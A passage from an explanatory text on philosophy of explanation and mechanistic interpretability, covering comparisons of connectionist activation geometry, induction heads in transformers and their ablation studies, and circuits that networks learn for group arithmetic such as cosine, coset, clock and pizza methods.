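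Clark himself sees a difficulty in saying that a given network has the property. In classical cognitive science, a system's processing depends on its explicit or tacit knowledge of the competence theory. On the standard connectionist view, which he takes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised part of what the network does, but the network doesn't do it by embodying the theory. The tens-and-units model could then predict many of a network's sums even if nothing in the network corresponded to tens or units. Clark contrasts this with what he calls a "rogue" account, on which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the competence theory. We can cite the theory as a program explanation of a network's answers only if something like the rogue account is true of that network.

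### Comparing networks by distance

We could also look for a common property in the *activations*, the values that the units take when the network receives an input. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space. Several people, including Garrison Cottrell, suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that the network encodes the proposition as this point. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a network has an activation pattern only while it is processing the input, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it.

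Activations are also hard to compare across networks. Another network may have six hidden units, which puts its points in a six-dimensional space, and even if it has four, there is no reason why its third unit should correspond to A's third. Aarre Laakso and Cottrell later avoided this problem in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) by comparing the distances between each network's activations instead of the activations themselves.

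Here is a small invented example. One network with two hidden units has the activations (0.9, 0.1) for a red surface, (0.8, 0.2) for an orange one and (0.1, 0.9) for a blue one. A network with three hidden units has (0.2, 0.2, 0.9), (0.2, 0.3, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) for the same surfaces. We can't match the units of one with the units of the other, but we can calculate how far apart each network places each pair of colours:

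| Pair of surfaces | Network with two hidden units | Network with three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Red and blue | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Orange and blue | 0.99 | 1.10 |

The correlation between the two columns is above 0.99. In both networks orange is close to red and far from blue. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 distances, so the 16 propositions that Networks A and B share would give 120 distances to compare.

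Laakso and Cottrell used their method on networks trained to sort the same things into categories. Some of the networks received the inputs in different codes, and some had different numbers of hidden units, but their hidden activations were still similar by this measure. The different codes matter because the distances between a network's hidden activations could just reflect the distances between its inputs. If two networks both receive orange and red as nearly identical strings of numbers, we would expect each network to have similar hidden activations for the two colours.

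This result weakens the charge of chaos. Networks can differ in their weights, inputs and even number of units, and still share a structure that a connectionist can state precisely. Each network's set of distances, like the angles between its feature directions, is a property of that network alone and could help explain what it does.

### Colours and faces

How far the result extends depends on the task. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method and applied it to a broad range of networks, including some that sorted colours. One of these had three hidden units and sorted surfaces into five colours by how much light each surface reflects at different wavelengths. The colour networks developed consistent arrangements, which also matched the way people judge colours to be related.

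Networks that categorised pictures of faces were less uniform. Townsend found that the relations between face categories could vary between networks, and might be artificial rather than the ones people see between faces. For example, two networks might both tell Ann, Beth and Carol apart, but one might place Ann's pictures nearer to Beth's and the other nearer to Carol's.

The tasks may account for the difference. Light from an orange surface is in some ways intermediate between light from a red surface and light from a yellow one, and a network can hardly learn to sort many such surfaces without picking up on that. A network trained only to identify whose face is in a picture isn't rewarded for placing Ann near Beth, so where it places them may depend on its starting weights or on accidents of the photographs. If so, stable distances across seeds are evidence about how much structure the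 task and the data impose, and we shouldn't expect them in general.

### What the clusters do

The points for different pictures of Ann will not coincide exactly, but they form a *cluster*, a group of points close together. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003) proposed that in many connectionist networks these clusters carry the content. Two slightly different activations then count as the same representation if they fall in the same cluster. Shea intends this partly as an answer to the claim that connectionist networks have no states with content.

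Shea also requires clusters to be more than a convenient summary. He says we must be able to identify whatever carries content by what is inside the system, and our description must map onto the causal processes there. But he also uses facts from outside the system. The samples a researcher feeds the network help to pick out the clusters, and the circumstances in which the network developed help to settle what each cluster represents. Like the training recipe, those circumstances affect the network's current output only through the weights, so a cluster that helps to explain an output does so because of where the activation falls and how the later weights act on it.

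We can check whether it does in the invented network with two hidden units. Suppose its output unit produces "warm" if the first hidden activation is larger than the second, and "cool" otherwise. The warm cluster is all the points within 0.2 of (0.85, 0.15), halfway between the points for red and orange. There, the first activation exceeds the second by 0.7. Moving 0.2 in the least favourable direction reduces the difference by 0.2 × √2, or about 0.28, and leaves 0.42, so every point in the cluster produces "warm".

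This is a program explanation in the full sense. The exact activation, say (0.9, 0.1), causes the output "warm", and being in the warm cluster ensures that some activation with that effect is present. This guarantee depends on the output weights, which we kept fixed while varying the activation. If we reversed their signs, the same cluster would produce "cool".

It is less clear whether the explanation is informative. A network like this one, with a single hidden layer and a simple output unit, can answer correctly only if its hidden activations for "warm" and "cool" are separate. Anyone who knows that the network answers correctly can infer the separation without looking inside. Finding it in all fifty networks would add little to the fact that all fifty do the task. The clusters are more informative if they are tighter than the task requires, or if a researcher can locate them without consulting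 the outputs.

The distances between clusters contain information that the network's answers do not, since "warm" and "cool" do not show whether orange is nearer to red than to blue. For the same reason, the answers may not depend on those distances. If we move the point for blue from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.7), its distance from orange falls from 0.99 to 0.71, but the network's answer is still "cool". The face networks suggest the same. If networks with different arrangements all sort the faces correctly, then correct sorting does not require any particular arrangement, though each arrangement might still matter in its own network.

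So Laakso and Cottrell's measurements describe the trained networks but do not by themselves show that the shared arrangement ensures anything. The arrangement could still program for other behaviour, such as a network's mistakes. If orange lies close to red, a small disturbance is more likely to turn "orange" into "red" than into "blue". The arrangement might also explain how a network generalises. Perhaps Network A answered yes to "Cats have legs" because its hidden units responded to cats much as they did to dogs, and it had learned that dogs have legs. A researcher could test this by keeping every weight fixed, shifting the hidden activation for "Cats have legs" away from the one for "Dogs have legs", and seeing at what point the answer changed.

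## Induction heads

Induction heads are a better candidate for a program explanation than the clusters in connectionist networks, because researchers know in some detail how the heads work and have removed them to see which abilities a model loses. They also appear in many models. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes induction heads, and the heads that assist them, as the canonical circuits for finding a match earlier in a text and copying what followed it.

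### How two heads complete a name

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how an induction head depends on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer. The previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and adds a record of the preceding token to the current token's list of numbers. The induction head uses these records to find the place to copy from.

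Take the text "Aldous Quimby met Aldous", and suppose each word is one token. To divide up its attention, a head computes a *query* from the list at the current position and a *key* from the list at each available position. It multiplies the query and a key entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives that position a score s. The attention to position j is then

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

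At the second "Aldous", the induction head's query matches any key that contains a record of "Aldous" as the preceding token. If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, the attention comes out as follows:

| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aldous | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | Quimby | Aldous | 6 | 0.993 |
| 3 | met | Quimby | 0 | 0.002 |
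| 4 | Aldous | met | 0 | 0.002 |

The head then adds what it extracted from position 2 to the current list. This raises "Quimby"'s *logit*, the number from which the model computes the word's probability. On a page of 1,000 tokens, a score of 6 would get only about 29% of the attention, so the head needs a clearer match on longer texts. The procedure doesn't depend on the particular words, so the same two heads would also complete a repeated string of nonsense.

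*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the sequence ABCAB in the same way. At the last B, the induction head attends to C because C's list contains a record of the B before it. According to the same review, the mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but they still retrieve a token by matching what came before it.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer of a standard transformer, the key for "Quimby" depends only on the word and perhaps its position. "Quimby" therefore gets the same score after "Aldous" as after "Peter". A first-layer head could find the earlier "Aldous", but copying from there would only give "Aldous" again. The induction head has to be in a later layer, after another head has recorded at "Quimby" which word came before it.

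*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turned this into a proof. Suppose Alice has k bits and Bob wants to know one of them. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so her message has to be at least k bits long. Now suppose a transformer reads Alice's bits in a row, with a question mark before the bit Bob wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. If the transformer can complete repeats, it will output the bit Bob wants, since that bit followed the earlier question mark.

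With only one layer, though, each head adds up one term per token, and no term depends on a neighbouring token. Alice could send Bob the totals for her own bits, and he could finish the calculation. If the transformer were small, these totals would take up fewer than k bits, which is impossible. So in a one-layer transformer that completes repeats in every text of a given length, the product of the number of heads, the size of the lists and the number of bits of precision must grow in proportion to that length. With two layers, the number of heads and the size of the lists can stay fixed, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length.

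### Thirty-four models

Olsson and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied 34 transformers. The small models had one to six layers, and some had only attention heads, without the *MLP layers* that standard transformers use to process each token separately. Another six, all standard transformers, had from 13 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

To find induction heads, the researchers gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time, which they call *prefix matching*, and if it also raised that token's logit. Random tokens stop a head from doing well just by recognising familiar phrases. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a current version of the score for prefix matching. If the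 sequence has N tokens before it repeats, and aᵢ,ⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, the score is

I = (aₙ₊₁,₂ + aₙ₊₂,₃ + … + a₂ₙ₋₁,ₙ) / (N − 1), with n = N

A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1. This formula measures only where the head attends, so a head can score highly without copying anything.

Induction heads formed abruptly early in training, and at the same time the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th, a measure now known as the *token-loss difference*. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and was then roughly the same for models of every size. Since loss is a logarithm, 0.4 means that the models typically gave the correct token a probability about 1.5 times as high at position 500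 as at position 50. Only the one-layer models did not show this change.

The models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as we would expect if the models had begun to rely on induction heads. They got better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A general improvement in language skills wouldn't explain why the models got worse there.

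Olsson and colleagues then altered the design so that a head's key for each token became a mixture of that token's ordinary key and the one before it:

new kⱼ = w · kⱼ + (1 − w) · kⱼ₋₁

Training sets the weight w, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key for "Quimby" can now contain information about "Aldous" without an earlier layer. With this modification, one-layer models also went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. This is better evidence than timing alone, because changing what an induction head requires also changed which models improved abruptly and when.

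They also removed heads one at a time from the small models. In the models with only attention heads, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. They had no such results for the six larger models, and they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most of this difference there as "medium" and correlational. One alternative they mention is that models learn to combine layers in general at this point, which would let several mechanisms form at once.

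The study also provides less evidence about seeds than one might expect from 34 models. The researchers trained each model only once, and all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Their results show that induction heads recur across sizes and designs, but not how often they recur when only the seed changes.

### Copying a phrase and learning a task

*In-context learning* is much broader than completing a repeated name, and researchers use the term in two ways. Olsson and colleagues meant that predictions improve as a text goes on. Others mean that a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as continuing "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" with "Lima". Copying can't solve this task, because "Lima" isn't in the prompt.

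Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs contain a compact summary of the task. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that Japan might be paired with Paris, and replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

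In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores to the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But function-vector heads usually also had higher induction scores than about 90% of the model's heads. Removing the top induction heads was therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads as well.

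The same attention head can both match repeats, as induction heads do, and carry information about a task, as function-vector heads do. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing only the induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy (how often the model gets a task right from examples in its prompt) about as little as removing random heads, while removing only the function-vector heads hurt it a lot.

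Having an induction head therefore doesn't program for few-shot learning in these larger models, since a model can keep its induction heads and still lose much of the ability. Induction heads also don't seem to make much difference to the ability, most of which can remain after they are removed. Both results could have been different if induction heads were the general mechanism of in-context learning. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, and Yin and Steinhardt take the change with size as evidence against strong universality.

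In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. The 2022 and 2025 results therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that both kinds of head contribute in three models with 3 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more in all three. In two of them, one that gains layers during training and one that reuses layers, induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a text.

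Models may still need induction heads as a stage in learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had scored highly on induction earlier in training, and they speculated that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by training a billion-parameter model while ignoring the loss on tokens it could predict by copying a repeated pair, which made up 31.7% of the training tokens.

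The model that ignored copyable tokens in training ended up with 66% lower accuracy on repeated random sequences than an ordinary model. Having less to learn from doesn't explain this. Partway through training, a model that ignored the same number of tokens at random got 93.5% of these sequences right, close to the ordinary model's 93.7%, while the model that ignored copyable tokens got only 13.3%.

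The model still learned tasks from examples. On 34 tasks that require the model to produce its own answer, it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers made sure that the right answer didn't appear among the examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. The abrupt change also never occurred. These scores are low, and the main comparison uses one seed, although two further runs showed similar trends. The training also didn't remove induction entirely, since one head still scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that few-shot learning can't begin until many induction heads suddenly form.

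### Is this fragility again?

The remaining, narrower claim is that an induction head explains why a model completes a repeated sequence. The difficulty is that this explanation can be circular. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) formally specifies an induction head as a function that takes a string and returns whatever followed the previous occurrence of the string's last symbol. If that is all the term means, then every model that completes repeated names contains an induction head, and citing one explains the completion no better than citing a glass's fragility explains why it broke.

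The objection still partly applies to Olsson and colleagues' definition. They define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences, because the weights of models with MLP layers are too hard to analyse directly. If we explain a model's ability to complete such sequences by saying that it has a head that makes it more likely to complete them, we learn roughly where the ability is, but not much about how it works.

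The reply is to define an induction head by its two operations, attending to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying it into the prediction. A model can behave perfectly without any head that does this. For example, a model could keep a running table of which word has followed which. On reading "Aldous Quimby", it would store the pair, and at the next "Aldous" it would look up the entry without attending to the earlier "Quimby". It would complete every repeated name but have no induction head. Fragility is different, because a glass that breaks whenever someone knocks it must be fragile.

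Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component at a transformer's output that points to an earlier position and adds the token there to the prediction. On repeated random sequences, their models with access to the whole text copied almost perfectly, while ordinary models got worse as the repeated part grew longer. Yet on sequences of 128 tokens, the new models had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones. Counting a model's induction heads is therefore not equivalent to measuring how well it copies. This is only a partial example of copying without induction heads, because the new models still have some and the added component itself carries out a version of the same computation.

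A head can also match prefixes without copying. Of the ten heads with the best prefix-matching scores in Şahin and colleagues' model, six attended to the correct token but made it less likely to be predicted.

A program explanation is supposed to cite a property that ensures the effect, and it is informative as long as we can identify that property independently, as we can with temperature. Without this condition, an explanation that cites induction heads may still seem circular, since a head that finds the right word and raises its logit will obviously help the model write that word. In small models with only attention heads, researchers can identify induction heads independently. Olsson and colleagues describe tests on the weights that show, without running the model on any text, whether a head matches on the preceding token and whether it copies. They compare this to a programmer recognising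 an algorithm in source code.

They could not do this for models with MLP layers, which include nearly all the language models people use. In those models, researchers mostly rely on where heads attend when a sequence repeats. This attention pattern is evidence about a process inside the model, not just its answers, but it is weaker evidence of how the whole circuit works.

Whether two models share the property also depends on how precisely we describe the operations. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous "Aldous" and copies its *position* into the list for the current one, instead of recording each token's predecessor. The later head then attends to the token one place after that position, "Quimby". The description "finds an earlier occurrence and copies what followed" covers both methods, while "matches on a record of the preceding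 token" covers only the usual one. The broader description better explains why GPT-2 and model A behave alike, but it leaves out how each of them finds the place.

### What the evidence supports

We can now ask the four questions about the property "containing a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed, on pages like this one". It is a property of a single model, and we can identify it without checking whether the model writes "Quimby". It ensures a realizer by definition, so we need evidence only that the model has the property and that the head was at work.

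A head's high prefix-matching score doesn't establish how much the model relies on it to complete copied text. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models, whose best heads scored between 0.869 and 0.978 on prefix matching, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Removing the best head significantly reduced the ability to complete copied text in three models, but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer beside the head could reduce this ability as much or more. In the GPT-2 models, other heads may have taken over, or the best-scoring head may never have mattered much.

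In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, described a partial test of whether a different realizer would have done as well. In two-layer attention-only models, his team replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern. For the previous-token head, the replacement attended exactly one token back and recovered 99% of the loss that removing the head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule that attended to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to also match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

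These substitutions changed where the heads attended but not what they copied. The experiments also measured average loss, which depends on much more than repeated names. Even so, the substitutions come much closer to Jackson and Pettit's test than a comparison of separate training runs does. The previous-token head passes almost perfectly. The remaining 25% for the induction head suggests that a real induction head does something more than the textbook procedure.

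Models without induction heads provide some evidence about whether the behaviour disappears without them. One-layer models of the standard design never form induction heads, and they don't improve much with more context. But Sanford and colleagues prove that a small one-layer model cannot complete repeats reliably by any method. Its failure is therefore evidence that the task needs something a single layer lacks, which a two-layer model might have supplied without induction heads.

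Models from before the abrupt change are a better comparison, since they have the same design as the later ones and could have used other methods. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when models learn to copy a string, they do so suddenly, and that two of the heads responsible show the previous-token and copying patterns. But many other things change during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) separates the induction head from these other changes in a transformer so simple that 19 quantities describe its training, three of which make up the induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the loss fell in much the same way and slightly sooner, so the other 16 weren't needed. Nobody can isolate an induction head this cleanly in a large model.

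The most direct test is to remove every induction head from a trained model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did this in three models predicting artificial sequences with a nested structure, a harder task than plain repetition. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so having some induction head seems to make a difference in those two models on this task. The model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still beat chance. The search may have missed some induction heads, or the model may have had another way of predicting the sequences. In the second case, its induction heads could program for its correct predictions without making a difference to all of them.

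## Networks trained on group operations

Small networks that do arithmetic are easier to study than language models. Nobody can list everything that affects a language model's next word, so researchers can only estimate how much of its copying depends on induction heads. Researchers can test an arithmetic network on every possible input, and the mathematics of the task often determines what a given circuit would do, so they can sometimes prove that a property of the network ensures the right answer. Researchers still disagree about what these networks learn, and much of the disagreement is over how to describe what different training runs have in common.

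### Groups, representations and cosets

A *group* is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The way we bracket a longer combination must not change the result, one element (the identity) must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, with 12 as the identity and 7 as the inverse of 5. More generally, the numbers from 0 to n − 1 form the *cyclic group* Cₙ under addition modulo n, where we subtract n whenever the total is n or more. In C₅, for example, 2 + 4 = 1.

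The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, called S₅. We combine two rearrangements by doing one after the other, and here the order matters. If we swap the first two of the cards ABC and then the last two, we get BCA, but if we do the swaps in the opposite order, we get CAB.

In mathematics, a *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For C₅, we can assign each number x the matrix that rotates the plane by 72x degrees. The matrices for 2 and 4 rotate it by 144° and 288°, so their product rotates it by 432°. This is the same as rotating it by 72°, so the product is the matrix for 1. Rotating by 144x degrees also works, so a group can have several representations. For shuffles of four cards, we can place one card at each corner of a tetrahedron and assign each shuffle the matrix that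 rotates or reflects the tetrahedron to move the cards in the same way. A much simpler representation is the *sign*, which is 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. A representation is *irreducible* if it doesn't split into smaller ones.

A *coset* is a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) or a shifted copy of one. In C₆, the numbers 0 and 3 form a subgroup, and its cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Of the 24 shuffles of four cards, six leave the last card where it is, and these six form a subgroup. The six shuffles that move the last card to first place form one of its cosets.

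### Adding with cosines

One way to add a and b modulo n is to give every possible answer c a score and pick the highest:

score(c) = the sum, over some chosen frequencies k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

A *frequency* is a whole number that fixes how far around a circle each step of 1 takes us. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or n, so every cosine equals 1, the largest value a cosine can have. The scores for 2 + 4 modulo 5 are as follows:

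| Answer c | Frequency 1 only | Frequency 2 only | Both frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

A network that uses either frequency will correctly answer 1. But the joint runners-up are 0 and 2 with frequency 1, and 3 and 4 with frequency 2. If noise in the network occasionally pushed a wrong answer to the top, a network using frequency 1 would mostly make different mistakes from one using frequency 2.

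Any frequency that shares no factor with n works by itself. The others give some different numbers the same score. Modulo 6, frequency 2 gives the same score to 1 and 4, because three steps of 120° make a full turn, and frequency 3 gives the same score to 1, 3 and 5. Some of these frequencies still work as a pair, as 2 and 3 do modulo 6.

The property of using some suitable frequency therefore programs for the right answer. With any suitable frequency, the right answer gets the highest score as long as the network computes the scores accurately. This holds even for frequencies that no training run has produced, so we don't have to infer it from a sample of seeds. The property doesn't program for the pattern of near misses, which depends on the particular frequency. It can explain why two networks both answer 1, but not why one of them ranks 3 second.

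### Multiplying matrices

Earlier work led by Neel Nanda had found the cosine method in networks trained to add modulo 113. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that it is a special case of a method for any finite group. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a of the group. In the general method, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined element. For each possible answer c, it multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix for the inverse of c and uses the *trace* of the product, the sum of its diagonal entries, as the score for c. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition modulo n, the matrices are rotations, and the trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ, so each score is twice the cosine in the formula above.

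The researchers looked for this method in a network with one hidden layer that had learned to combine shuffles in S₅. Its scores for the 120 possible answers closely followed the traces of two representations, the sign representation and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. These two patterns explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the scores with a mixture of the two patterns reduced the loss by 70%.

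The network's table for turning shuffles into numbers could have used up to 120 independent dimensions but used only 17, 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 dealt only with the standard representation, seven dealt only with the sign, and two were never active. The researchers could recover the entries of ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity. When they removed the part of this activity that corresponded to ρ(ab) for the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for pure guessing among the 120 answers.

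Chughtai and colleagues then trained two designs of network on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that every network used the method. But when they trained 50 networks on S₅ with different seeds, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Most often a network learned two, usually the sign and standard representations. Some learned representations with 5 × 5 matrices, and none learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but they did not learn the rest in strict order of size. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

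If this account of the method is right, it supports an unusually good program explanation. Multiplying the matrices of some suitable representation and taking the trace is a property of an individual network, and we can describe it without mentioning the network's answers. The representation can vary from seed to seed, but any suitable one provably gives the right answer. The standard representation is suitable because it gives each of the 120 shuffles a different matrix, while the sign alone is not, because 60 shuffles share each sign.

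### Counting cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same network design on S₅ and S₆ and concluded that it uses a different method. Suppose we shuffle a row of five cards twice. The first shuffle moves the first card to some position, and the second moves the card in some position to the end of the row. The first card ends up last exactly when these two positions are the same.

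A neuron can check this with addition alone. If the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the first shuffle adds the value of the place to which it moves the first card, and the second subtracts the value of the place from which it moves a card to the end. The total is 0 only when the two places are the same, as in 2 − 2 when both are the second place. The neuron then applies a *ReLU*, which turns negative numbers into 0, so it is active only when the total is positive. A second neuron with the opposite signs is active when the total is negative. When either neuron is active, it raises the scores of the shuffles that do not take the first card to last place.

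The shuffles that take the first card to last place form a coset. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and knowing which ones contain the combined shuffle is enough to identify it.

For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched all subgroups of S₅ or S₆ for one whose cosets matched its behaviour. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of these hardly varied within a coset. Removing every neuron that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

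Stander and colleagues also tested the account by altering the networks. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of what one shuffle contributes to the neurons, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs. They then replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets a single neuron distinguish zero from every other value. The loss fell, and they point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this.

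The networks' scores don't show which account is right. If each pair of neurons were a perfect on-off switch, a candidate answer would miss out on a contribution for every card it sends to the wrong place, so candidates would rank by how many cards they send to the right place. The trace for the standard representation is this number minus one. For example, a candidate that gets three of the five cards right has a trace of 2, while the right answer has a trace of 4. A network that counts cosets would therefore produce scores that look like traces without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case of the sign representation.

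Either method would give the right answer, so correct answers do not show which one a network uses. The method we attribute to networks also affects which of them we count as alike. Stander and colleagues found circuits for a ten-element subgroup that involved one representation in some runs and a different one in others. These circuits count as the same on the coset account but not on the matrix account.

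### The clock and the pizza

Networks that add on a circle can also use the circle in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some used a *clock* circuit, which adds the angles of a and b and gives the cosine scores above. Adding angles requires multiplication, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention can do this multiplication.

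Other networks used a *pizza* circuit, which averages the two points on the circle. Modulo 5, the points for 2 and 4 are at 144° and 288°, and their average lies inside the circle in the direction of 216°. The average for 3 and 3 is in the same direction, and the average for 0 and 1 is in the opposite direction, at 36°. These pairs all add to 1, so their averages lie on one line through the centre. To find the answer, the network only needs to work out which line the average is closest to. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

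The pizza circuit gives the scores

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

For 2 + 4 modulo 5 with frequency 1, the extra factor is 0.31, so the right answer scores 0.31 and the runners-up score 0.10. For 3 + 3, the factor is 1, so the scores are those in the table. The ranking is the same for both sums, but the right answer's lead is less than a third as large for 2 + 4.

The factor can also be 0. On a 12-hour clock with frequency 1, the points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their average is at the centre, so every answer scores 0. When n is 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. A clock network restricted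 to three circles got every sum right.

The design of the network influenced which circuit it learned. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of a network's attention was learnable, from none (every position gets the same weight) to all. Networks with little learnable attention mostly developed pizzas, and those with a lot mostly developed clocks. Wider networks needed more learnable attention to develop clocks instead of pizzas. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for arranging the numbers on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and the researchers left these for later study.

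### Searching for what the circuits share

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and cosets are all versions of one method. They take the idea from the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, suppose we want a number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. The first condition gives the coset {2, 5, 8, 11, 14} and the second gives {4, 9, 14}, so the answer is 14, the only number in both.

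Addition modulo a prime such as 59 has no useful cosets, so the researchers introduce *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Modulo 5, the order around the circle is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 for frequency 1 and 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 for frequency 2. The number 1 and its neighbours therefore form the approximate coset {0, 1, 2} for frequency 1 and {3, 1, 4} for frequency 2. Each set contains exactly the answers with positive scores for its frequency in the table, and the right answer, 1, is the only number in both sets.

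McCracken and colleagues prove that a network needs surprisingly few frequencies to do this reliably. If it uses m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

If n is 59 and δ is 0.25, eight frequencies are enough for the right answer to lead by more than 2 with a probability of 90%. If n is 5,900, we need only 14. The guarantee is only statistical, like the one in the flask example, since a few choices of frequencies give a poor lead. The theorem also assumes plain cosine scores, and the extra factor in the pizza algorithm would reduce the lead for some pairs.

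McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers. When they replaced the values fed into the neurons with fitted cosine curves, the networks still made no mistakes across a wide range of settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed a second kind of curve. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of n, as the theorem would suggest, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no learned table for the inputs. Those networks used about n/2 frequencies, and the researchers say they don't know why.

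*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by an overlapping team, goes further and disputes that clocks occur in practice. For a given frequency, write θ for the angle that it assigns to a number. A typical neuron in the first layer then receives

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

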